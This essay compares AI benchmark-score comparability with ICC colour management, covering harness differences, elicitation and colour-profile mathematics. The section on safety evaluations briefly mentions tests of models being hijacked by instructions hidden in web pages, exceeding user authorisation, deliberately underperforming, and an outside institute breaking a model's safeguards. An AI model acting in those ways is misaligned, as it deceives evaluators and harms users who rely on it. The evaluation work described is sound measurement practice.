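# Could a shared reference benchmark do for AI evaluation scores what the ICC profile connection space does for colour?

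## Why two developers' scores on one benchmark may not compare

AI developers describe their models largely by benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, often in a table beside competitors' scores. The scores in such a table often come from different test runs. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, most scores for other developers' models come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards. A shared reference benchmark is one idea for making such scores comparable, and it borrows from the way scanners, screens and printers exchange colours.

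A case from 2023 shows how far apart two test set-ups can put the same model. LLaMA was a family of language models from Meta. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that the largest member, with 65 billion parameters, scored 63.4% on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, tested the same model for its public leaderboard with software from the non-profit EleutherAI and got a much lower number. To find out why, its staff ran eight models through three programs that each compute an MMLU score: one from the Berkeley team that created the exam, one from Stanford's HELM project, and EleutherAI's. They published the results, here in percent, in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

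| Model | Berkeley code | Stanford HELM | EleutherAI code (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The exam questions were identical, but the programs differed mainly in how they got an answer from the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Berkeley's code compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. HELM had the model generate text and gave credit only if it wrote the correct letter. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each letter together with the sentence after it. The prompts also differed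 slightly in wording, as EleutherAI's left out the line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options.

EleutherAI's contributors have since rewritten their code to match Berkeley's, and Hugging Face set about rerunning its leaderboard. A year later, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models retested the major models with one set of prompts, except for Claude, which needed different ones, and checked the results against the developers' own figures. Scores still depend on the set-up, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one 2026 model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

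### From a task to a recorded score

A *harness*, in the broad sense, is everything besides the model and the tasks that affects a score, including the prompts, tools, agent loop, budget, computing environment and scoring code. Some people use the word more narrowly. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a piece of evaluation software, such as EleutherAI's. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses it only for the structure that faces the model, and lists the environment and the scoring separately. The broad sense is more useful for comparing developers' scores, because a difference in any of these parts can change the score.

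Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a good benchmark for following that path. It has 66 jobs, in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proof, that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Suppose a developer wants to know how its model does on one of them.

The developer has to choose which version of the model to test. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but differ in their safeguards, which block some requests in areas like cybersecurity and biology. Mythos scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable scored 55.8%, and blocked requests presumably account for much of the gap. The developer also sets the reasoning effort, which is roughly how much reasoning the model writes out before it acts.

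Developers may also prompt their models differently, because they can add their own instructions to the benchmark's task description. The clearest example is another test, FrontierCode, where a model fails a programming task if it edits files outside the task's scope. Anthropic found that asking Fable 5.1 to be brief reduced such edits, but reported the score without that request because the official evaluation does not contain it. OpenAI ran its own model, GPT-6 Astra, with an extra message that told it, among other things, to avoid unrelated cleanup. The message resembles one in OpenAI's coding product, and the company says it did not optimise the wording for the test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, lists the two results side by side, with 64.5% for Astra and 63.6% for Fable 5.1. Readers cannot tell how much of the 0.9-point lead is due to the message.

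Even simple question sets can also be run in different ways. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Each used a different prompt template, and their default temperatures (the setting for randomness in a model's choice of words) ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI thinks the prompt typically matters little for current reasoning models on a test this simple. The prompt matters more on longer tasks.

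In a Terminal-Bench job, the model repeatedly proposes a command, and a program runs it and returns the output. That program is the *scaffold*, the part of the harness that lets a model act over many steps, with tools and memory. It determines which tools the model has, what happens after an error, and what is kept when the session grows longer than the model can read at once. Some scaffolds summarise the earlier part of the session, and others lose it. Anthropic used its own scaffold, Claude Code, in a "bare" mode. The 37.3% it quotes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the public leaderboard, whose operators ran that model in OpenAI's Codex CLI.

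Evaluators also have to decide when the model must stop. They can set a *token budget*, which limits how much text a model may read and write while attempting a task (a token is a word or part of one), or they can limit the time or number of attempts. On ProgramBench, where models rebuild existing software from scratch, Anthropic used the same scaffold as the benchmark's public code but dropped the six-hour limit. OpenAI advises that if a score is still rising as the budget grows, evaluators should describe it as performance under that harness and budget, because the model may be capable of a higher score.

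The computer that runs the test can slightly affect the score. Earlier versions of Terminal-Bench were sensitive to memory and time limits. Version 4.0 relaxes both, but Anthropic suspects that which company hosts the test machines still affects a few tasks.

After the model finishes, hidden tests check its work, and the evaluator needs a rule for cases such as refusals. The testing company Vals AI let other Claude models step in whenever Fable 5.1 refused. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives two sets of scores, one counting the assisted tasks normally and one counting them all as failures.

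Finally, developers can differ in how they turn many attempts into one score. Anthropic averaged 15 attempts per task at maximum effort to get Fable's 55.8%. OpenAI lists 57.9% for Astra, and its rule is to publish the highest score at any effort level. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to raise a score somewhat. Anthropic puts the standard error of its own score at between 1.6 and 2 points, so Astra's 2.1-point lead is about as large as that error, even before accounting for any differences in the harness.

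Most of these choices bear on *elicitation*, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give. A developer knows how its own model behaves and has good reason to look for the settings that suit it. Whether it should use them depends on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to score every model's output by the same criteria, but to let prompts and settings vary when they want to learn what a model is capable of. A prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. The Network also advises evaluators to tune their settings on different tasks from the ones they report, so that the settings are not simply fitted to the test. Two developers could follow all of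 this advice and still use different harnesses.

Readers could allow for the differences if they knew them, but usually they do not. Batzner and colleagues' project has collected some 230,000 published results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, model providers had disclosed settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time and had named the platform serving the model in 2% of cases.

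### What a model can do and how it behaves

All the examples so far are *capability evaluations*, which measure what a model can do. A *safety evaluation* measures what a model refuses, resists or tends to do. It might test whether the model declines to help build a weapon, whether instructions hidden in a web page can hijack it, or whether it goes beyond what its user authorised.

A test's subject matter does not determine whether it evaluates a model's capabilities or its safeguards. ExploitBench, in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks, is a capability evaluation, even though the people most interested in the result may be worried about safety. OpenAI ran it with the production safeguards switched off, whereas a test of the safeguards needs them on. A refusal may be the right response in a test of safeguards, but in a capability evaluation it hides what the model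 can do.

Developers publish both capability and safety scores. Anthropic covers capabilities, safeguards, agentic safety and alignment in separate chapters. Benchmark creators also publish capability scores on their leaderboards, as do independent testers such as Epoch AI and Vals AI. Outsiders also test safety. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute broke through GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that Apollo, another outside evaluator, checked whether the model would underperform on purpose.

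Scores that cover several developers are harder to find for safety than for capability. In OpenAI's tables for Astra, all six coding rows include a score for at least one Claude model, but only one of the six alignment rows does. Four of the alignment rows are internal OpenAI benchmarks. OpenAI also doesn't settle how outside evaluators should test a model's tendencies, because a harness that supports longer work may change the kinds of unwanted behaviour that appear. An answer that holds for capability scores may therefore fail for safety scores, so the two need separate treatment.

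### The proposal

If every developer ran one common set of reference tasks in its own harness, the results would help show how the harnesses relate to one another, and each developer could use that relation to convert its remaining scores to a shared scale. Colour management does something similar for devices. A technician measures how a printer reproduces known colours and records the result in a profile, a file that relates the printer's numbers to a standard colour space called the profile connection space. A scanner with its own profile can then pass colours to the printer through that space. In the proposal, the harness corresponds to the printer, the reference tasks to the known colours, and the shared scale to the profile connection space.

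The colour analogy is a way of testing this idea rather than a description of an established programme, and little groundwork exists so far. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Batzner and colleagues have built a common file format for results, which they call a translation layer, but it converts the records without converting the scores. Their database keeps LLaMA's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 as two valid entries. A user can look up why the scores differ but cannot convert one into the other.

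A technician knows the colours on the test chart, but a score on the reference tasks depends on both the model and the harness. A developer that gets 80% may have a strong model or a harness that raises scores. Hugging Face could isolate the effect of the code in 2023 because it ran the same eight models through all three programs. Developers who each run only their own model would lack that overlap, so the proposal probably also needs *reference models* that run through several harnesses so that evaluators can compare the harnesses.

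### Ranking, differences and prediction

How much the proposal has to do depends on what people want from comparing two scores, and the 2023 figures help distinguish the possibilities.

Someone choosing a model may only need to know which is better. Berkeley's code and HELM ranked the top five models in the same order, so either would have been enough, but EleutherAI's code put Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B. Mixing scores from different harnesses, as a table of developers' own figures does, can be even more misleading. If LLaMA-30B's score comes from Berkeley's code and LLaMA-65B's from EleutherAI's, the smaller model appears to lead by almost ten points, although it trails whenever the same harness, any of the three, scores both.

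Someone following the pace of progress needs to know how much better one model is than another. Two harnesses can rank models in the same order but show different gaps between them. LLaMA-65B beat LLaMA-7B by 28.5 points in Berkeley's code and by 14.6 in EleutherAI's, so one point in EleutherAI's code corresponded to about two in Berkeley's.

The hardest task is to predict from a model's score in one harness what it would have scored in another. A colour profile does the equivalent for colour, and the full proposal depends on doing it for evaluation scores. It was easy between HELM and Berkeley's code, since no model's score moved by more than 2.4 points. No fixed correction could have worked between Berkeley's code and EleutherAI's, because LLaMA-65B lost 14.8 points and Falcon-7B gained 9.6. A sloping line drawn through the scores of the smallest and largest LLaMA models does better, at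 least within that family. It predicts the 30B model's EleutherAI score to within half a point and the 13B model's to within three. But it predicts 44.8% for Falcon-40B, which actually scored 52.7%, because the change of code affected Falcon differently from LLaMA. Statisticians call an effect that differs from model to model an *interaction*, and it means that a conversion worked out on one developer's models can be badly wrong for another's.

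## How colour management carries a colour from one device to another

The attempt to convert scores between two test programs failed for Falcon-40B, but the equivalent conversion between two devices works well enough that photographers and print shops rely on it every day. Nobody has to compare the two devices directly. One person can measure a scanner and another can measure a printer years later, and software can still use the two sets of measurements to convert colours from one device to the other through the profile connection space.

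### Why device numbers are not colours

A pixel in a digital image usually consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (RGB). On a screen, these numbers control the brightness of three tiny lights, so the resulting colour also depends on the lights themselves. The triple (255, 0, 0) turns the red light fully on and the other two off. If one screen has a slightly orange red light and another has a deeper one, the same triple produces two different reds. Televisions side by side in a shop often show different colours even though they all receive the same signal.

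Most colour printers work with amounts of ink, typically cyan, magenta, yellow and black (CMYK). The same amounts look different on glossy paper and on newsprint, so the printed colour depends on the paper as well as the printer. A scanner converts light from a photograph into numbers, which depend on the scanner's lamp and sensors. An RGB triple is therefore incomplete without a named device, much like a benchmark score without a named harness.

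### Calibration and characterisation

Technicians calibrate a device and then characterise it before they can translate its colours. *Calibration* means bringing the device to a known state. On a screen, technicians set the brightness, the tint of the white, and how quickly the light increases as the signal goes from 0 to 255. On a printer, they set how much of each ink goes onto the paper. *Characterisation* means measuring what the device does in that state, without changing it.

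Calibration alone rarely makes two devices match. Two screens can have the same brightness and white but different red lights, and adjusting the brightness won't make the reds match. A badly adjusted screen can still have an accurate characterisation, as long as it stays as it was when measured. If its owner turns up the brightness the next day, the measurements no longer describe it accurately.

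People often use "calibration" to mean both calibration and characterisation. DICOM's *Service Class Specifications* (2022), part of the standard for exchanging medical images, uses "calibration" for the process that produces a display's or printer's profile. In stricter usage, that process is called characterisation.

### From a test chart to a profile

Suppose a print shop starts using a new paper. The technician calibrates the printer and then prints a test chart, a sheet of coloured patches each made from a known mix of inks. The printer's colour corrections have to be off, or the technician would be measuring them as well. A standard chart for four-ink printing has 1,617 patches.

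When the ink is dry, the technician measures every patch with a spectrophotometer, which shines its own light on the patch and records how much is reflected at each wavelength. The International Color Consortium's *Profile*, an introduction from the industry body behind the profile format, specifies that the light should fall on the print at 45 degrees while the sensor points straight down (or the other way round), with a black backing behind the sheet. People who follow these rules in different places should get nearly the same readings from the same print.

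The technician now has 1,617 pairs, each made up of an ink mix and the colour it produced. For a screen, software shows the patches one after another while a sensor resting against the glass measures them. For a scanner, someone measures a chart beforehand, and the technician scans it to see what numbers the scanner gives for each colour. All three procedures produce a list that pairs device numbers with measured colours.

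A list of pairs covers only a tiny part of what a device can receive. An ordinary screen accepts 256³ triples, or about 16.8 million, so software has to fit a general conversion to the measurements. This is fairly easy for screens, because red and green together give the sum of the light each gives alone. The software first fits a *tone curve* for each of the three lights, which relates the signal to the amount of light. The two are far from proportional. On a screen that follows sRGB, the usual standard for images on the web, a signal of 128, about half the maximum of 255, gives only 22% of the full light. A 3×3 matrix then converts the three amounts of light into a standard colour. Its nine numbers are the measured colours of the three lights at full strength, with three numbers for each.

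Inks do not add up in this way, because each ink removes some of the light that the paper would otherwise reflect, and overlapping dots interact. Printer profiles therefore use a lookup table, a grid of ink mixes with a colour stored for each, and software estimates the colours in between. A table with nine steps for each of four inks has 9⁴ = 6,561 entries, about four times as many as the chart has patches, so most of the entries are themselves estimates. The number of measurements a good profile needs depends on how predictable the device is. A few dozen patches can be enough for a predictable screen, but printers usually need hundreds or more.

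A careful technician also tests the conversion on patches that the software did not use to fit it. If the conversion predicts their colours closely, it will probably work for other ink mixes too.

The software then saves the conversion as a *profile*. A printer's profile normally holds conversions in both directions. One goes from inks to colour, which lets a designer preview a print on screen, and the other from colour to inks, which the printer needs to reproduce an image. The profile's maker has to use some judgement in the second, because different ink mixes can give the same colour. A grey, for example, can come from black ink alone or from cyan, magenta and yellow together.

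The file format has been stable for a long time. The International Color Consortium's *ICC Specifications* dates the first version to 1994, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted the format in 2005 as ISO 15076-1. The current edition, ISO's *Image technology colour management* (2025), or ISO 15076-1:2025, follows the consortium's own specification, ICC.1:2022. It adds fields for high-dynamic-range video and other descriptive data and remains fully compatible with earlier editions.

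Each file opens with a 128-byte header that records details including the type of device, the kind of numbers it uses and the standard colour space on the other side of the conversion. The curves, matrix or tables follow. The file can also hold background information, such as the chart measurements, the viewing conditions and the date of the last calibration. A program with no prior information about the device can read the file and use the conversion.

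### The profile connection space

All these conversions go to or from the profile connection space (PCS), which has two versions, CIEXYZ and CIELAB, named after the International Commission on Illumination (CIE).

CIEXYZ goes back to experiments from the 1920s, in which 17 people looked at a small patch of coloured light and adjusted a mixture of three other lights until the two looked the same. The CIE averaged their settings and in 1931 published the result as a *standard observer*: three curves, written x̄, ȳ and z̄, that give the weight of each wavelength in a typical person's colour matches. A colour then needs only three numbers. For a printed patch the first is

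X = k Σ S(λ) R(λ) x̄(λ)

where the sum runs over all visible wavelengths λ, S is the light falling on the patch, R is the share of it that the patch reflects, and k is a constant that gives a perfect white Y = 1. The formulas for Y and Z use ȳ and z̄ instead. Y also measures lightness, because the CIE chose ȳ to follow the eye's sensitivity to brightness.

This calculation discards most of the physical detail. Light from a screen and light from a print can have very different spectra and still give the same X, Y and Z. The standard observer then sees the same colour, as long as the viewing conditions are also the same. Colour translation depends on this, because a printer cannot reproduce a screen's spectrum but can often reproduce its X, Y and Z values.

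The CIE's system still leaves a choice between two standard observers (the second is for larger patches), two arrangements for measuring prints, and many standard light sources. Two technicians who chose differently would get different numbers from the same sheet, so the consortium fixed one option for each. The PCS uses the 1931 observer, the measuring arrangement described above, and the light source D50, which represents a warm daylight. Under D50, a perfect white has the values X = 0.9642, Y = 1 and Z = 0.8249.

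Many devices have a different white. According to the International Color Consortium's registry of colour encodings, sRGB's white is D65, a bluer daylight with X = 0.9505, Y = 1 and Z = 1.0891. It still looks white to someone who has been looking at the screen for a while, because the eye adjusts to the prevailing light. Profile makers imitate that adjustment with a calculation called *chromatic adaptation*. The usual method, the Bradford transform, turns X, Y and Z into three values that roughly represent the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor. It multiplies each value by the ratio of the new white's response to the old white's, then converts the results back to X, Y and Z. From D65 to D50, the factors are about 1.06, 0.98 and 0.75, so the main change is a cut of about a quarter in the blue response. The whole operation fits into a single matrix, which the International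 Color Consortium supplies.

The profile should also record which adaptation its maker used, an entry that older sRGB profiles often lacked. The profiles on the International Color Consortium's *sRGB Profiles* page include it and give the white as D50. This avoids the colour casts that older profiles sometimes caused in one conversion mode, even though the screen's three lights had not changed.

CIELAB contains the same information as CIEXYZ in a form that is closer to how people judge differences. In XYZ, a step that is obvious between two dark colours may be invisible between two light ones. CIELAB evens this out with cube roots:

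L\* = 116 f(Y/Yₙ) − 16

a\* = 500 [f(X/Xₙ) − f(Y/Yₙ)]

b\* = 200 [f(Y/Yₙ) − f(Z/Zₙ)]

Here Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values of the white, which in the PCS is D50. The function f(t) is the cube root of t when t is above (6/29)³, or about 0.0089. For smaller values it is the straight line 7.787t + 0.1379, which avoids the cube root's steep slope near black. L\* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. a\* runs from greenish (negative) to reddish (positive), and b\* from bluish (negative) to yellowish (positive).

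The straight-line distance between two colours in CIELAB roughly measures how different they look. Many people start to notice a difference at around 2 units when the colours are side by side, although the measure exaggerates differences between very vivid colours. XYZ and CIELAB convert into each other exactly, so a profile can use either, and the software reads the header to find out which. Screen profiles with a matrix use XYZ, where the values of combined lights add together, while printer tables tend to use CIELAB, whose even steps suit a grid.

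### A red on two screens

To see how the parts work together, suppose a picture made for an sRGB screen stores a red as the triple (255, 0, 0), and someone opens it on a Display P3 screen. Apple uses this type of screen, which has more vivid reds and greens, in its phones and computers.

The tone curves change nothing here, since a signal of 255 means full light and 0 means none. The colour is therefore sRGB's red light at full strength. In the sRGB standard, X makes up 64% of this light's total X + Y + Z, Y makes up 33% and Z makes up 3%. The red, green and blue lights at full strength must together produce the white D65, which requires the red to have Y = 0.2126. The proportions then give X = 0.4124 and Z = 0.0193.

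These values assume a D65 white. Anyone who makes an sRGB profile has to adapt them to D50 first, according to the website Nine Degrees Below. The Bradford transform turns them into X = 0.4360, Y = 0.2225 and Z = 0.0139, which are the numbers in the profile's matrix.

For CIELAB, each value is divided by that of the D50 white, which gives 0.45223, 0.22248 and 0.01687. All three are above the threshold, so the formulas use their cube roots, 0.76757, 0.60595 and 0.25650:

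L\* = 116 × 0.60595 − 16 = 54.3

a\* = 500 × (0.76757 − 0.60595) = 80.8

b\* = 200 × (0.60595 − 0.25650) = 69.9

The red is now in the PCS, with no trace of the screen it came from. To show it on the P3 screen, the software needs the amounts of that screen's red, green and blue light (r, g and b) that add up to the same X, Y and Z. The P3 profile's matrix supplies the three equations:

0.5151r + 0.2920g + 0.1571b = 0.4360

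0.2412r + 0.6922g + 0.0666b = 0.2225

−0.0011r + 0.0419g + 0.7841b = 0.0139

The solution is r = 0.8225, g = 0.0332 and b = 0.0171. The software then runs the tone curves backwards to find the signals that produce these amounts of light, multiplies them by 255 and rounds to get (234, 51, 35). Because of the tone curves, 3% of full green light needs a signal as high as 51. The P3 screen uses less than its full red, plus a little green and blue, to match the duller red of the sRGB screen.

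The effect of leaving out the conversion is easy to calculate as well:

| Screen | Signal | L\*, a\*, b\* | Distance from the original red |
|---|---|---|---|
| sRGB | (255, 0, 0) | 54.3, 80.8, 69.9 | – |
| Display P3, with conversion | (234, 51, 35) | 54.3, 80.8, 70.2 | 0.3 |
| Display P3, without conversion | (255, 0, 0) | 56.2, 94.5, 98.9 | 32 |

The error of 0.3 comes from rounding the signals to whole numbers, and nobody would see it. The error of 32 is plainly visible, even allowing for CIELAB's exaggeration of differences between vivid colours. These figures are for screens that match their profiles exactly. A real screen adds errors that depend on how well someone measured it and how much it has changed since.

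The negative number in the third equation is a by-product of adapting a very pure red from D65 to D50, not a mistake. No lamp gives off a negative amount of light, but the 2025 edition of the ISO standard states explicitly that XYZ values in the PCS can be negative.

This red was also an easy case because the P3 screen can show it. When a colour falls outside a device's range, or *gamut*, the software must replace it with another, following a rule called a rendering intent.

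### Ten profiles instead of ninety conversions

Without a common space, a company that moves colours between any two of its ten devices would need a conversion from each device to each of the other nine, or 90 in total. With the PCS, it needs ten profiles. An eleventh device would require twenty more direct conversions, ten in each direction, but only one more profile.

The number of conversions grows quickly because each way of operating a device counts separately. ISO's example is a printer with a new type of paper. A shop with three printers and five papers has 15 combinations. Connecting them all directly would take 15 × 14 = 210 conversions, and each new paper would add more. ISO considers connecting every combination directly impractical and gives this as the reason for using a reference colour space.

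Because profiles share a common space, a camera maker can write one without knowing which printers its customers will buy. The picture file can carry the camera's profile, and the computer that prints the picture has the printer's. A program called a colour management module joins the two during printing. The International Color Consortium describes the PCS as a virtual destination for the first conversion and a virtual source for the second. Any two profiles will work together if their makers used the same definition of the space.

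Devices still use their own colour values, so nobody has to store pictures in XYZ or redesign a printer to accept it. ISO considers it impractical to make every system use one encoding, apart from a few widespread defaults such as sRGB. Letting devices keep their own values probably helped the format spread, since manufacturers could adopt it without changing how their machines work.

Everyone has to agree on the space in the middle, and that took some time even for colour. The International Color Consortium revised its specification in 2001 to remove ambiguities from earlier versions. In 2016 it added a second, more flexible architecture called iccMAX for jobs that a fixed space of three numbers cannot handle, such as passing on a complete spectrum. It still recommends the ordinary format for almost all purposes. The consortium could build on XYZ, which the CIE had published more than sixty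 years before the first ICC profile. It had to choose among established options for observer and light source, but it did not have to invent a scale. AI evaluators have no measure of comparable standing to build on.

### What the method depends on

Three conditions make this work, and a harness would have to meet them too before anyone could profile it in the same sense.

The measuring instrument has to be independent of the devices. A spectrophotometer has its own lamp and sensor, and its user checks it against a white tile of known reflectance, so its readings do not depend on which printer made the patch. If a shop used its scanner to measure its printer instead, a patch that came out too dark could mean that the printer used too much ink or that the scanner's lamp was weak, and measuring more patches would not show which. The two errors might even cancel out, so that copies made on that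 scanner and printer looked right but each machine produced wrong colours when paired with any other. Instruments also have errors, but technicians can find them by measuring samples whose values a standards laboratory has established.

The device's response also has to be repeatable, because a profile predicts what a device will do from what it did on the day of the measurement. Screens change as they warm up and fade over the years, and printers vary with humidity and from one batch of ink to the next. Technicians can measure a printer's variation by printing the same chart several times and comparing the readings. If the same patch varies by 3 units from print to print, no profile can reliably predict its colour to within 1 unit. Small random variations average out over repeated measurements, but slow drift does not, so print shops recalibrate regularly and make new profiles when recalibration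 is no longer enough.

Finally, the response has to depend only on the input signal. A screen profile gives one colour for (234, 51, 35), regardless of what the rest of the screen is showing. Some televisions dim their lights in dark scenes, many OLED screens reduce their brightness when most of the picture is white, and some phones shift their colours to suit the lighting in the room. With such features on, the same triple gives different colours at different times. Even if the screen is repeatable, in that the same picture always looks the same in the same room, the profile will be wrong for many pictures. Technicians generally switch these features off before they measure and leave them off afterwards.

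Scanners have the same problem, but no switch can remove it. Their sensors do not weight the wavelengths exactly as the standard observer does, so two materials with the same X, Y and Z can look identical to a person and still give different numbers in the scanner. A profile made from a chart on photographic paper works well for photographs on similar paper but may be noticeably off for a watercolour or fabric. The error depends on the combination of scanner and material, just as the effect of EleutherAI's code depended on whether the model was LLaMA or Falcon. Archives and museums can reduce the error by making a separate profile from a chart of each kind of material, but they then have to know what they are scanning to choose the right profile.

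## Where colour translation loses information

An sRGB screen's red converts almost perfectly to a Display P3 screen. P3's strongest red has no exact match on the sRGB screen, because it lies outside that screen's gamut, the range of colours it can show.

### A red the screen cannot show

Suppose a photograph made for a P3 screen contains that screen's full red, (255, 0, 0). The P3 profile turns it into X = 0.5151, Y = 0.2412 and Z = −0.0011 in the profile connection space (PCS). The software then needs the amounts of the sRGB screen's red, green and blue light that would give the same values. The inverse of the sRGB matrix, as listed in Russell Cottrell's *The RGB-XYZ Matrix Calculator*, supplies them:

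r = 3.1342 × 0.5151 − 1.6172 × 0.2412 − 0.4907 × (−0.0011) = 1.22

g = −0.9787 × 0.5151 + 1.9161 × 0.2412 + 0.0334 × (−0.0011) = −0.04

b = 0.0720 × 0.5151 − 0.2290 × 0.2412 + 1.4058 × (−0.0011) = −0.02

To match this colour, the sRGB screen would have to run its red light at 122% of full power and give off negative amounts of green and blue light. Better measurements would not help, because every signal the screen accepts produces a colour inside its gamut, and a conversion can only output one of those signals.

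ISO's version of the profile format allows some of its tables to hold device values below 0 and above 1, which the device itself cannot produce. Software that keeps these values could later send the full red to a screen that can show it. The loss becomes permanent when the software replaces them with values between 0 and 1.

The simplest replacement is to clip each number to the nearest allowed value, which gives (255, 0, 0), the sRGB screen's full red. This red is 32 CIELAB units from the colour in the photograph. The developer tools of WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, distinguish this clipping from ordinary conversion. According to WebKit's *Wide Gamut Color in CSS with Display-P3*, a menu offers "Convert to sRGB" for a colour inside the sRGB gamut and "Clamp to sRGB" for one outside it.

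Clipping also merges different colours. All 22 P3 signals from (234, 0, 0) to (255, 0, 0) become (255, 0, 0) on the sRGB screen, so the shading on a red petal can turn into a flat patch. Nobody can restore the shading from the converted file, because it no longer records which of the 22 reds each pixel had.

P3's red is also brighter than sRGB's and has a slightly different hue, as Menke (2023) pointed out in a discussion of web colour standards, so clipping does more than weaken the colour. Software could instead keep the brightness by mixing in grey until all three numbers are in range, which gives a paler red of roughly (255, 38, 54). Whether that is better than (255, 0, 0) depends on what the picture is for.

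Li and Habekost note in *ICC Profile Creation and Modeling Errors* that converting RGB pictures for four-ink printing often clips colours, so the print can match only some of the original colours.

### Four rendering intents

The profile format handles the choice through *rendering intents*, which state the purpose of a conversion. There are four:

| Rendering intent | What it preserves | What it gives up | Typical use |
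|---|---|---|---|
| Media-relative colorimetric | Colours inside the gamut, measured relative to the white of the paper or screen | The tint of the original white, and colours outside the gamut | Pictures that mostly fit the new gamut |
| ICC-absolute colorimetric | Colours inside the gamut as measured, including the colour of the paper | Some detail in the highlights, and colours outside the gamut | Proofs |
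| Perceptual | The general look of a picture | Exact matches, even for colours the new device could show | Photographs |
| Saturation | Vividness | Exact matches, and sometimes hue | Charts and diagrams |

The two colorimetric intents differ in how they treat white. In ISO's measurements for a US magazine printing standard, the blank paper has X = 0.7067, Y = 0.7346 and Z = 0.5703. In CIELAB that is about L\* = 88.7, a\* = −0.3 and b\* = 3.6, a slightly yellowish off-white. The media-relative intent multiplies X, Y and Z by the factors that turn this paper into the PCS white, L\* = 100, a\* = 0 and b\* = 0. It applies the same factors to every other colour, which raises the standard's black from about L\* = 9.1 to 11.8.

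If the magazine page is then printed on brighter paper, the media-relative intent leaves the blank areas free of ink, while the ICC-absolute intent adds a faint tint to imitate the magazine's paper. A publisher wants that tint in a proof, which is a trial print that shows how the magazine will look, but in a family photograph it would look like a stain.

The perceptual intent changes colours more freely. A slide projected in a dark room can show highlights about twice as bright as an ordinary white surface, while paper reflects only about 90% of the light that falls on it. A perceptual conversion from slide to print therefore compresses the highlights so that they stay distinct. The perceptual intent can likewise make the petal's moderately strong reds a little duller to leave room for the strongest ones. The petal keeps its shading, but reds that the sRGB screen could have matched exactly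 no longer match.

Profile makers decide how to do this, partly by taste. Imatest's *Algorithms and reference formulas*, from a company that makes image-testing software, warns that accurate colour is not necessarily pleasing, and attributes the success of the slide film Fujichrome Velvia to its exaggerated colours. The saturation intent leaves just as much to the profile maker. It suits a bar chart, where strong, distinct colours matter more than exact shades.

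Someone therefore has to state a purpose before any conversion of P3's red can be called correct. Even then, two valid profiles can replace the same red with different colours, because ISO does not specify how a colorimetric conversion should treat colours outside the gamut, except that the treatment should suit the intended use. A profile also doesn't have to contain more than one of the intents. The simple matrix profiles that describe most screens have no separate perceptual conversion, so a user who selects "perceptual" for one of them will usually get a clipped red anyway.

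### The version 2 ambiguity and its repair

In a perceptual conversion, the scanner's profile adapts the picture to the profile connection space (PCS), and the printer's profile adapts it to the paper. The two steps work together only if both profile makers have the same idea of how a picture in the PCS should look.

Early versions of the ICC specification were vague about how dark black should be in the PCS. They described the picture in the PCS as an ideal print, whose white reflected all the light and whose black could reflect none. No real print has such a black, and profile makers could interpret the description differently. Suppose the scanner's profile puts the darkest shadows at L\* = 0, as on the ideal print, while the printer's profile puts them at L\* = 10, as on a real one. Everything between 0 and 10 may then print as solid black. If the two are reversed, the blacks come out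 grey. Each profile might still work well with others from the same company.

Engineers at Hewlett-Packard objected in 1995 that the specification required an unambiguous space but gave no numerical values for the conditions that defined it. It also let each company choose its own method of converting into that space, although published models of colour appearance were known to disagree. The engineers proposed explicit defaults, such as a light level of 500 lux. They also wanted to let profiles record their own viewing conditions, so that software could adjust for them during conversion. Otherwise, every combination of settings needs its own profile. In their example, three printers, each with three papers, two black-ink settings, two dot patterns and two viewing conditions, needed 72 profiles, whereas 9 or 18 adjustable profiles would have been enough.

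The consortium revised the specification in 2001, as version 4, to fix these ambiguities. *Yet further improvements to the ICC specification*, its account of the revision, reports that they had led to misinterpreted whites and blacks, and that even the same pair of profiles could give slightly different results in different software. Version 4 kept a fixed PCS but defined the perceptual reference much more precisely. The current definition is an imaginary print whose white reflects 89% of the light and whose black reflects about 0.31%, a ratio of 288 to 1. The print is viewed against a grey surround that reflects 20%, under D50 light at 500 lux, with a small allowance for stray reflections. Both halves of a conversion can now use the same black, at about L\* = 3.1.

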